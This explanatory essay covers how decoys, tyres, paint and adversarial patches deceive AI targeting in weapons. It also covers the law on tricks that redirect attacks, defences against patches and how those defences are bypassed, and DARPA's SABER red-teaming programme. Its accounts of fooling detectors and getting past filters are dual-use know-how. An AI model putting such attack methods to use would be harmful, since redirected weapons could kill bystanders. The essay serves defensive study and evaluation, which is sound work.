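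The timing supports this explanation. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow cruise missiles, which find their targets this way, and had begun to use a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile with an infrared seeker. Around the time Storm Shadow arrived, Russia painted large parts of the hulls of its Black Sea Fleet warships black. It also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, which would make little sense as protection against explosions.

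In 2024 The War Zone reported in a headline that the US military had confirmed that Russia was covering aircraft with tyres to confuse image-matching missile seekers. In the article, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, says that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. Her statement supports the idea that the tyres could work against some models, but it doesn't show what Russia intended or that a missile ever missed because of them.

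Moore used the example to argue that soldiers should be able to label new images and have a model retrained quickly. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. Her point is sound, but it concerns models that look for planes in overhead images, while a missile matches an infrared image from its own angle of approach. The obvious test is to compare the same parked aircraft with and without tyres, using the missile's own seeker, but no such results are public.

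Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025, was not that test. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that footage showed tyres on the wings of aircraft under attack. In *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Analysts using satellite images verified that at least 11 bombers were destroyed, according to Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*. The larger figure includes damaged aircraft and types other than bombers. By either count, the tyres failed to stop the attack as a whole.

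But these were small drones, not cruise missiles, and people had chosen the targets. Nobody has published how many of the drones lost their link and finished the attack on their own. A pilot looking at the picture would easily have recognised a bomber with tyres on it.

### Decoys in the Iran war

The 2026 war against Iran offers little clear evidence of how well decoys work against AI-assisted targeting, although the United States used AI to help select targets on a large scale. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) noted in March that it was unclear how, and how far, the Maven system and other AI tools were involved, and the most popular stories about Iranian decoys were unconfirmed or false.

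ProPakistani's *Iran Reportedly Use Decoys of F-14 Fighter Jets to Trick US-Israel Airstrikes* (2026) cited reports that Iran had used thermal paint to imitate fighter jets on the ground. It also said that some analysts on social media thought an Mi-17 helicopter shown being hit in an Israeli video might be a painting on asphalt. SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* found that a widely shared picture of painted aircraft was fake, and that no official had confirmed the helicopter was a decoy. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) reported that footage of an inflatable Iranian tank was also fake, and mentioned online claims that Iran had 900,000 such dummies.

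These stories make Iran look good and embarrass its opponents, which helps explain why they spread. Israel and the United States have reason to be slow to admit hitting a painting. According to Klare, the White House said that American forces had struck about 1,500 air defence targets, and claimed that every target they struck was legitimate. That count would include any decoy that nobody recognised.

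Iran may have bought or built many decoys, and some may have drawn fire. Even if a strike on a painted helicopter were confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether software or an analyst had identified it as a target.

The better-documented deception was aimed at Iran. Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets* reports that before the war Israel and the United States put out inflatable aircraft and camouflage nets and staged armoured vehicle manoeuvres to mislead Iranians studying satellite images. The account describes the deception of human analysts, not AI, and comes from an Israeli outlet reporting its own side's success.

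### Which cases involved a weakness in AI?

A decoy gun can fool a person as well as a model, because it looks like a gun. An adversarial pattern is computed to fool a model and can fail completely on a person. The Marines' tricks and the bombers' tyres fall between these two. They could exploit gaps in what a model has learned, but nobody needed a computer to design them. Jamming attacks the radio link and doesn't deceive the detector.

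| Case | What interfered with the system | Would it mislead a person? | Evidence that it misled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marines and the DARPA detector | Unfamiliar shapes and movements | Probably not | One official's account of a test |
| Decoy guns at Zhurihe | Imitation guns and signals | Yes | The winning side's account |
| Lancet-3 and the debris pile | Unknown | Probably not | Video of an error, but no known trick |
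| Tyres on bombers | A broken-up outline | No | A general remark about vision models |
| Iranian helicopter | Paint, if it was a decoy | Possibly | None |
| Jamming in Ukraine | Loss of the radio link | Not applicable | None, since it attacks the link |

There is no confirmed public case of a computed adversarial pattern being used in combat. An army that had a working one would keep it secret, so someone may have used one. But armies also have good reasons not to bother with them. Printed patterns lose much of their effect at a distance and on models they weren't designed to fool, while nets, decoys and jammers work against many systems without any knowledge of their software.

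### Does deception slow the spread of autonomy?

Jamming cuts off the pilot, which gives armed forces a reason to use weapons that can finish an attack alone. But visual deception can fool the software in those weapons, which is a reason to keep a person who can look at the picture. A defender who uses both could first cut the link, leaving the weapon to choose between a real vehicle and a decoy without human help.

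So far jamming has had a larger visible effect than deception. It gave Ukraine and Russia a practical reason to adopt machine vision despite its early faults, because a drone that sometimes locks on to the wrong object is still better than one that jamming nearly always brings down. An alternative is the fibre-optic drone, which resists jamming and keeps the pilot in control, though the cable limits its range. Where fibre is practical, an army can avoid both jamming and machine vision's mistakes.

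Deception could still persuade armies to withdraw a system. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik (2024) points out that an adversary may not care which errors a system makes, as long as its owner loses faith in it and shuts it down. The Ukrainian units that found machine vision unreliable in 2025 and switched to fibre-optic control had also lost faith in a system, although immature software was a bigger reason than enemy deception.

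Deception can also shift the danger to other people. A drone that fails to identify a tank as a target may hit a tree or a bus instead, or hit nothing. The Lancet that struck a debris pile presumably hurt no one, but the same error in a town could kill bystanders.

### Who is responsible when a trick redirects an attack?

International humanitarian law permits ruses such as camouflage and false signals. If a ruse makes a weapon miss its target, the side that fired it normally remains the attacker and must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. Kwik asks when those duties pass to the deceiving side. He imagines an army that makes an enemy weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, which would draw fire away from the army's own soldiers and onto shoppers.

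Kwik starts from the legal definition of an attack as an act of violence. Computer code, like a printed pattern, isn't violent in itself, but many states accept that a cyber operation counts as an attack if whoever launches it intends or expects violent results. Kwik applies the same test to tricks against AI. A commander who can foresee that a pattern will send an enemy weapon into people or buildings is launching an attack through that weapon, even if the commander doesn't care what it hits. The commander must then weigh the likely civilian harm and reduce it where possible, for example by using the trick only when few civilians are nearby.

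This goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a statement of the law of armed conflict published by experts in 2020. Under the manual, someone who deliberately directs another side's weapon, or intends it to strike indiscriminately, takes on the attacker's duties. If they only foresee indiscriminate strikes, the duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik objects that the owner often can't detect a pattern before it takes effect. In that case, neither side would weigh the danger to civilians.

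Not every trick counts as an attack under this test. Hiding a soldier from a detector makes violence less likely, so Kwik sees less reason to call it an attack. Poisoning a dataset is also less likely to qualify, because the poisoner can't foresee when or where the enemy will use the finished model. A backdoor is the strongest candidate, because whoever plants it can choose when and where the error happens.

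One objection is that the owner chose to field a weapon that a pattern could fool. Kwik acknowledges that most people would blame a tank crew that obeyed a crude fake order over the radio and killed civilians. Moving responsibility to the defender might make armies less careful about what they deploy. Kwik answers that the owner still has a duty to monitor the weapon and make it reliable, even when the other side counts as the attacker. This duty covers only tricks the owner could foresee and identify.

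William Boothby, another specialist in the law of weapons, compares some countermeasures to a parry, in which a defender deflects a blow without choosing where it lands. In his view, this does not make the defender the attacker. The argument is persuasive when troops have seconds to react and can't calculate where a drone will go next. It is weaker when an army prints a pattern weeks ahead and decides where to hang it. Kwik accepts that some tricks have consequences too uncertain to count as attacks, so he and Boothby disagree mostly about harm that the defender can foresee but doesn't intend.

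During the Second World War Britain sent Germany false intelligence reports, presumably to protect the real targets, and the reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik uses this as an example of a trick whose author doesn't mind what the enemy hits instead, but it raises a harder problem for his stricter rule. If foreseeable harm is enough to make a trick an attack, Britain was attacking its own civilians, a conclusion few lawyers would welcome. Kwik justifies the rule partly by saying that owners can't detect patterns designed to fool AI, but Germany couldn't easily check the reports either.

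Even if a trick does not count as an attack, the general duties to spare civilians still apply, and they rule out a trick that will obviously send a weapon into a crowded street. The main duty that does not apply is the duty to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Making a machine label soldiers as Red Cross staff may also be perfidy, which the law forbids, because it involves pretending to have protected status. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, so the answer may depend on whether an operator saw the false label.

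Kwik's test also depends on what the defender knew or intended, which investigators can rarely establish directly. He suggests inferring knowledge or intent from the technique, since a backdoor that activates on command leaves little doubt about its author's purpose. The weapon's owner usually holds the records that show what went wrong, and may also have the most to gain from blaming the enemy.

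## Which defences work, and how are they tested?

Published defences against adversarial patches often do well until the attacker learns how they work. A force can also limit the harm by repairing a fooled model quickly or by making a weapon stop when its readings look doubtful. These defences and measures supplement sensor fusion, consistency checks, backdoor searches and air-gap controls, none of which changes how the detector itself responds to a patch.

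### Training on attacked examples

In adversarial training, the model sees attacked images with correct labels while it learns. Ideally, the developer would find parameters *θ* that do well against the worst patch *P* an attacker could make:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{P}\ L\big(f_\theta(x_P),\,y\big)\right]$$

where *x_P* is the image with the patch in it, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the error. Nobody can be sure of finding the worst patch, so developers compute a few strong ones, train on them and hope that the protection extends to others.

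An attacker can then compute a new patch against the hardened model. Bayer and colleagues repeated this cycle of attack and retraining for five rounds with YOLOv10. The training barely affected performance on unpatched images, where average precision stayed at 0.58 or 0.59, but new patches kept working. When the team trained on just one new patch in each round, patches lowered precision by an average of 0.10 more than plain grey squares did. Training on all the earlier patches as well gave better protection, but the team still concluded that adversarial training was not enough by itself. Patches from later rounds also worked better against other models, so an attacker with a copy of a hardened detector may end up with a more versatile patch.

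Other defences have reduced accuracy more. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite adversarial training that lowered accuracy on clean images by up to 20 percent, and a detector defence that lowered average precision by 36 percent. Their own method is meant for defenders with fewer than 1,000 labelled aerial images. During training, it puts patches of random pixels on the cars and blacks out the background, so that the detector learns to rely on the car itself. The method adds no processing time per frame.

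The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on clean images, and under attack it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best rival defences. The tests included printed patches and attackers who optimised against the hardened detector. But the main experiments used a fixed camera above a street, so they provide little evidence of how the defence would work on a drone that changes height. Blacking out the background might also help against strips laid around a car, which seem to exploit the surroundings, but these tests covered only roof patches.

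### Finding and removing the patch

Some defences look for an area of the picture that resembles a patch and blur it or black it out before the detector receives the picture. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine such methods on 11 person detectors. The table shows six of them.

| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision under attack | When the attacker knows the defence |
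|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31% | |
| NutNet | Areas unlike those in clean pictures | 77% | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Areas whose content differs from their surroundings | 76% | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 72% | A smoother patch gets past it |
| SAC | Shapes that a model has learned to recognise as patches | 61% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually dense detail | 59% | Avoiding it weakens the patch |
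| DIFFender | Areas unlike those in clean pictures, with some randomness | 56% | Randomness makes it harder to attack |

PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a drone in flight, even though it looks like the best choice. It also did worse than many of the other defences on photographs of printed patches, because it mistook people for patches and removed them. Cleaning an image can even make detection slightly worse. YOLOv7, the detector that the patches affected least, scored 65 percent under attack with no defence and 64 percent with NutNet.

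PAD's resistance to informed attackers may not last either. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of computing gradients through the complex model PAD uses. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found that seven of nine recent defences owed their apparent strength to gradients that were hard to compute. They bypassed six completely and one partly, for instance by approximating the gradients. Jedi has a sounder basis, because an attacker who removes the dense detail it detects also removes much of what makes the patch work.

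How well filters work also depends on which patches their developers had seen. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, the best classifiers recognised patches they had been trained on almost perfectly, but an enemy would presumably use a new one. Training on more varied patches can help a great deal. After Zheng's team retrained SAC on a larger collection of patches, precision against one unfamiliar pattern rose from 4 to 71 percent, though another method improved only from 18 to 22 percent on the same pattern.

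Papers on newer filters report good results. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a filter that raised a recent detector's average precision under attack from 73 to 89 percent. Combining the filter with adversarial training worked better than adversarial training alone. The *PatchBlock* filter (2026) is light enough for the small computers that drones carry. It restored an image classifier's accuracy from zero to 78 percent, although that test ran on a laptop.

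A defender can also keep changing the detector. *AdROD* (2026) generates varied versions of one, so an attacker has to find a single patch that hides an object from many models at once. It withstood attackers who knew its components, including those who also accounted for how it chooses between versions. This is an exception to the usual pattern, though the evidence would be more convincing if the defence also survived an independent attempt to break it.

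### Guarantees against any patch

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the model's output for a given image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, provided the patch stays within the assumed limits.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to road signs. This method uses 36 overlapping square masks, placed so that any patch of the permitted size fits completely under at least one. The software classifies the picture once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it accepts that answer. If some differ from the majority, it takes each masked picture that produced a different answer and adds a second mask, trying every position. If the answer for one of those pictures stays the same with every second mask, the software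 accepts that answer. Otherwise, it accepts the majority answer.

This works if the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. When an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks covers it completely, so the picture is the same as the clean sign under that mask. The classifier then gives the correct label wherever the second mask goes. If a different first mask leaves the patch exposed and the classifier gives a wrong label, one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label to the correct one. The software can therefore reject the wrong label and return the correct one, whatever the attacker prints.

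The guarantee requires the classifier to be right under every combination of masks. With *k* masks, and counting each mask used alone, the number is

$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2}=\frac{36\times 37}{2}=666$$

A single failure removes the guarantee for that image. Road signs are difficult because one mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. With an ordinary classifier, Saxena's team could certify only 4.8 percent of images. Training the classifier on masked signs raised this to 60.0 percent, for patches covering up to 2.4 percent of the picture. Accuracy on clean images fell from 99.2 percent for an ordinary undefended classifier to 93.7 percent with the defence. The team tested only digital patches, but the proof does not depend on which patches they tried.

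The method's slowness is a bigger problem for a weapon, because it runs the classifier 36 to 666 times per image. If each run takes 5 milliseconds, that takes 0.18 to 3.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 4 to 67 metres.

The size limit is also a problem because a patch fills more of the picture as a weapon approaches its target. With the camera in the earlier example and a picture 640 pixels square, a patch 2 metres wide would grow from 0.3 percent of the picture at 40 metres to 5 percent at 10 metres, passing the 2.4 percent limit at about 15 metres. A designer can allow for larger patches, but then the masks hide more of the scene. In *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a certified defence for pictures with several objects, average precision on clean images fell from 86 to 70 percent as the assumed patch size increased. The guarantee nearly disappeared for patches covering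 32 percent of the picture.

Guarantees for detectors are rarer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard as the first provable protection against patches that hide objects, with a loss of less than 1 percent in ordinary performance. A guarantee sets a minimum for the images it covers, but a defence without one can still do better on average. When Zheng and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 with a single patch, average precision was about 69 percent with either of two certified defences and 87 percent with NutNet, which has no guarantee.

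Developers also normally certify clean images whose labels they know. After deployment, an image may already contain a patch, and its correct label is unknown. *MRCert* (2026) found that PatchCleanser could certify none of the adversarially patched images in these conditions. Its own defence could certify some of them, though it was slightly less accurate on clean images.

### Repair after a failure

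Zhang and colleagues at RAND compare attacks on AI to the contest between radar and countermeasures in the Second World War. In July 1943, for example, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and German engineers had to adapt their equipment. Both sides could expect their devices to fail at some point, so it mattered how quickly they noticed a failure, withdrew the device and issued a better one.

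The RAND team considers it often trivial to retrain a model against a specific attack once it is known. How long it takes to notice the attack is still hard to predict. Suppose a pattern makes the model miss 20 vehicles a day and analysts recheck one image in a hundred at random. They will find the first miss after five days on average, and may take it for an ordinary error. They would probably need to find several similar misses before they suspected a connection, and that might take weeks.

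Faster retraining does not shorten that wait. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that developers can now retrain the driving software from RACER, its off-road military vehicle programme, in a day instead of weeks. That is the time needed to adapt to new terrain, which a unit knows it has entered. After an attack, the developers would first have to work out what had gone wrong and collect examples of it.

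They would also have to test the repair. In one of Bayer and colleagues' set-ups, detectors trained only on the latest patches did worse against the previous round's patches than the detectors they replaced, so a hurried update could bring back an old weakness. Keeping spare models ready would save time, but in the RAND team's small experiment, models each trained on a third of the data were only 10 to 12 percent accurate under attack, compared with 18 percent for one trained on all the data. The Pentagon team would also need weeks to train personnel in any new procedures.

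Updating weapons with no data link takes even longer, because somebody has to carry the new model across the air gap, check it and load it into each one. If that takes ten minutes per drone, five technicians would need about four working days for 1,000 drones in one warehouse, and longer if the drones were spread along a front. A munition already in flight has to finish its mission with the old model. A permanent link would speed up updates but give the enemy another way into the system.

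Electronic warfare units already face this problem. A separate RAND report describes how the US Air Force reprograms its equipment as enemy radars and other emitters change. It calls the growing complexity and adaptability of those emitters an "enormous challenge" for the organisation whose job is to provide these updates.

### When a weapon should stop or ask

Even before anyone repairs a flawed model, the weapon using it can do less harm if it detects that something is wrong. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that, if a weapon could not complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator.

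A machine's options depend on its design. A ground vehicle can stop and a quadcopter can hover, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying and will eventually run out of fuel. A missile in its final dive can only continue, turn away or disable its warhead. Referring the decision to a human requires a working communications link, which jamming may have cut.

A simple rule for when to abort compares the possible gain with the possible harm. If a correct strike is worth *B*, a mistaken one costs *C*, and *p* is the probability that the target is right, the weapon should attack only when

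$$pB>(1-p)C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a mistake is nine times as bad as a correct strike is good, *p* must be above 90 percent. This threshold protects civilians, but it also lets an enemy prevent a strike by lowering the weapon's confidence, without having to hide the vehicle. One patch in the Adelaide field tests lowered a car's score by only about a quarter, too little to hide it. But a car that normally scores 0.95 would then score 0.71, and a weapon that treated the score as a probability would not attack.

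RACER's software, for example, adjusts the vehicle's speed and path as a precaution when something looks unusual, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*. DARPA compares this to a driver who slows down on seeing a badly parked car and a cluster of traffic cones. An enemy could put out cones to trigger this response. The University of Florida's projected pattern exploited a similar precaution by triggering a car's automatic braking. Iran also says that its capture of the American RQ-170 drone began with jamming that triggered a fallback, making the aircraft head for home.

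Referring doubtful cases to people gives attackers another target. Zhang and colleagues suggest analysing each image at several sizes, because a patch is unlikely to work at all of them. A person could then review any image that gave conflicting results. But they warn that decoys could overwhelm the reviewers until a unit had to ignore its AI.

Removing the fallback would be worse, because the weapon would then act on suspect readings. It is better to make triggering the fallback less useful to the enemy. A force could record where its drones abort and send another drone there with a different sensor, so that repeated aborts in one place help reveal what is there. It could also vary the route a drone takes home. An enemy may still gain time by triggering the fallback, but that is less dangerous than redirecting the weapon.

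### From GARD to SABER

In 2019, DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that funded theory, defences and shared test tools. Its public resources included APRICOT, a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches. These resources gave researchers a common basis for comparing defences, mostly on individual models.

The current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests complete machines outdoors. It aims to build a red team that combines physical tricks, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, explained the change in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, saying there were "more areas of vulnerability than just the model", including the surroundings, sensors and data links.

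*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a plan for two nine-month exercises. In the first, a red team tries to reduce the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle. The second uses a rotary-wing drone that has to complete reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team would succeed if it made the ground vehicle overcautious, so the first exercise could show how easily an enemy can provoke a fallback.

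According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), testers will work with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. "Hidden-box" presumably means that they know almost nothing about the system. They must consider several sensors at once, such as cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. A person will supervise the machines, and the team will also test poisoned data pipelines. These tests should fill some of the gaps in the published experiments, most of which gave the attacker full knowledge and tested a single sensor.

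DARPA scores the red team with the formula

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

*P* is the system's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights *θ* sum to 1. DARPA wants *R* to rise 40 percent above its starting value by the last experiment. Suppose the weights are equal, *T* and *C* start at 1, and an attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 60 percent of normal. Halving the time and cost would raise *R* by about 60 percent even if the vehicle slowed no further. The score therefore measures the testers' efficiency, and a higher score would not necessarily mean that they had found a more serious weakness.

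SABER also does not develop defences. DARPA says in the FAQ that it is "not interested in defense", though the testers will share what they learn with the teams that own the machines. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) therefore has a misleading headline. The contract, worth $3.9 million, pays for attack techniques and assessment tools.

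DARPA had planned to start SABER in early November 2025, with four months of preparation before the ground exercise. But the BAE contract came in February 2026, and in May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year contract worth $4 million, so the tests probably started later than planned. Neither exercise appears to have produced public results so far. Detailed results may never appear, because the programme is classified and DARPA must approve anything its contractors publish.

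DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that the "operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown". The statement was still there in January 2026, and Military Aerospace repeated the warning in February. It is still true of the public evidence. The Pentagon's testing office was still working out how to assess AI in fiscal year 2025, and published trials of patches and filters have mostly tested models without the vehicles, operators and electronic warfare that SABER is meant to include.
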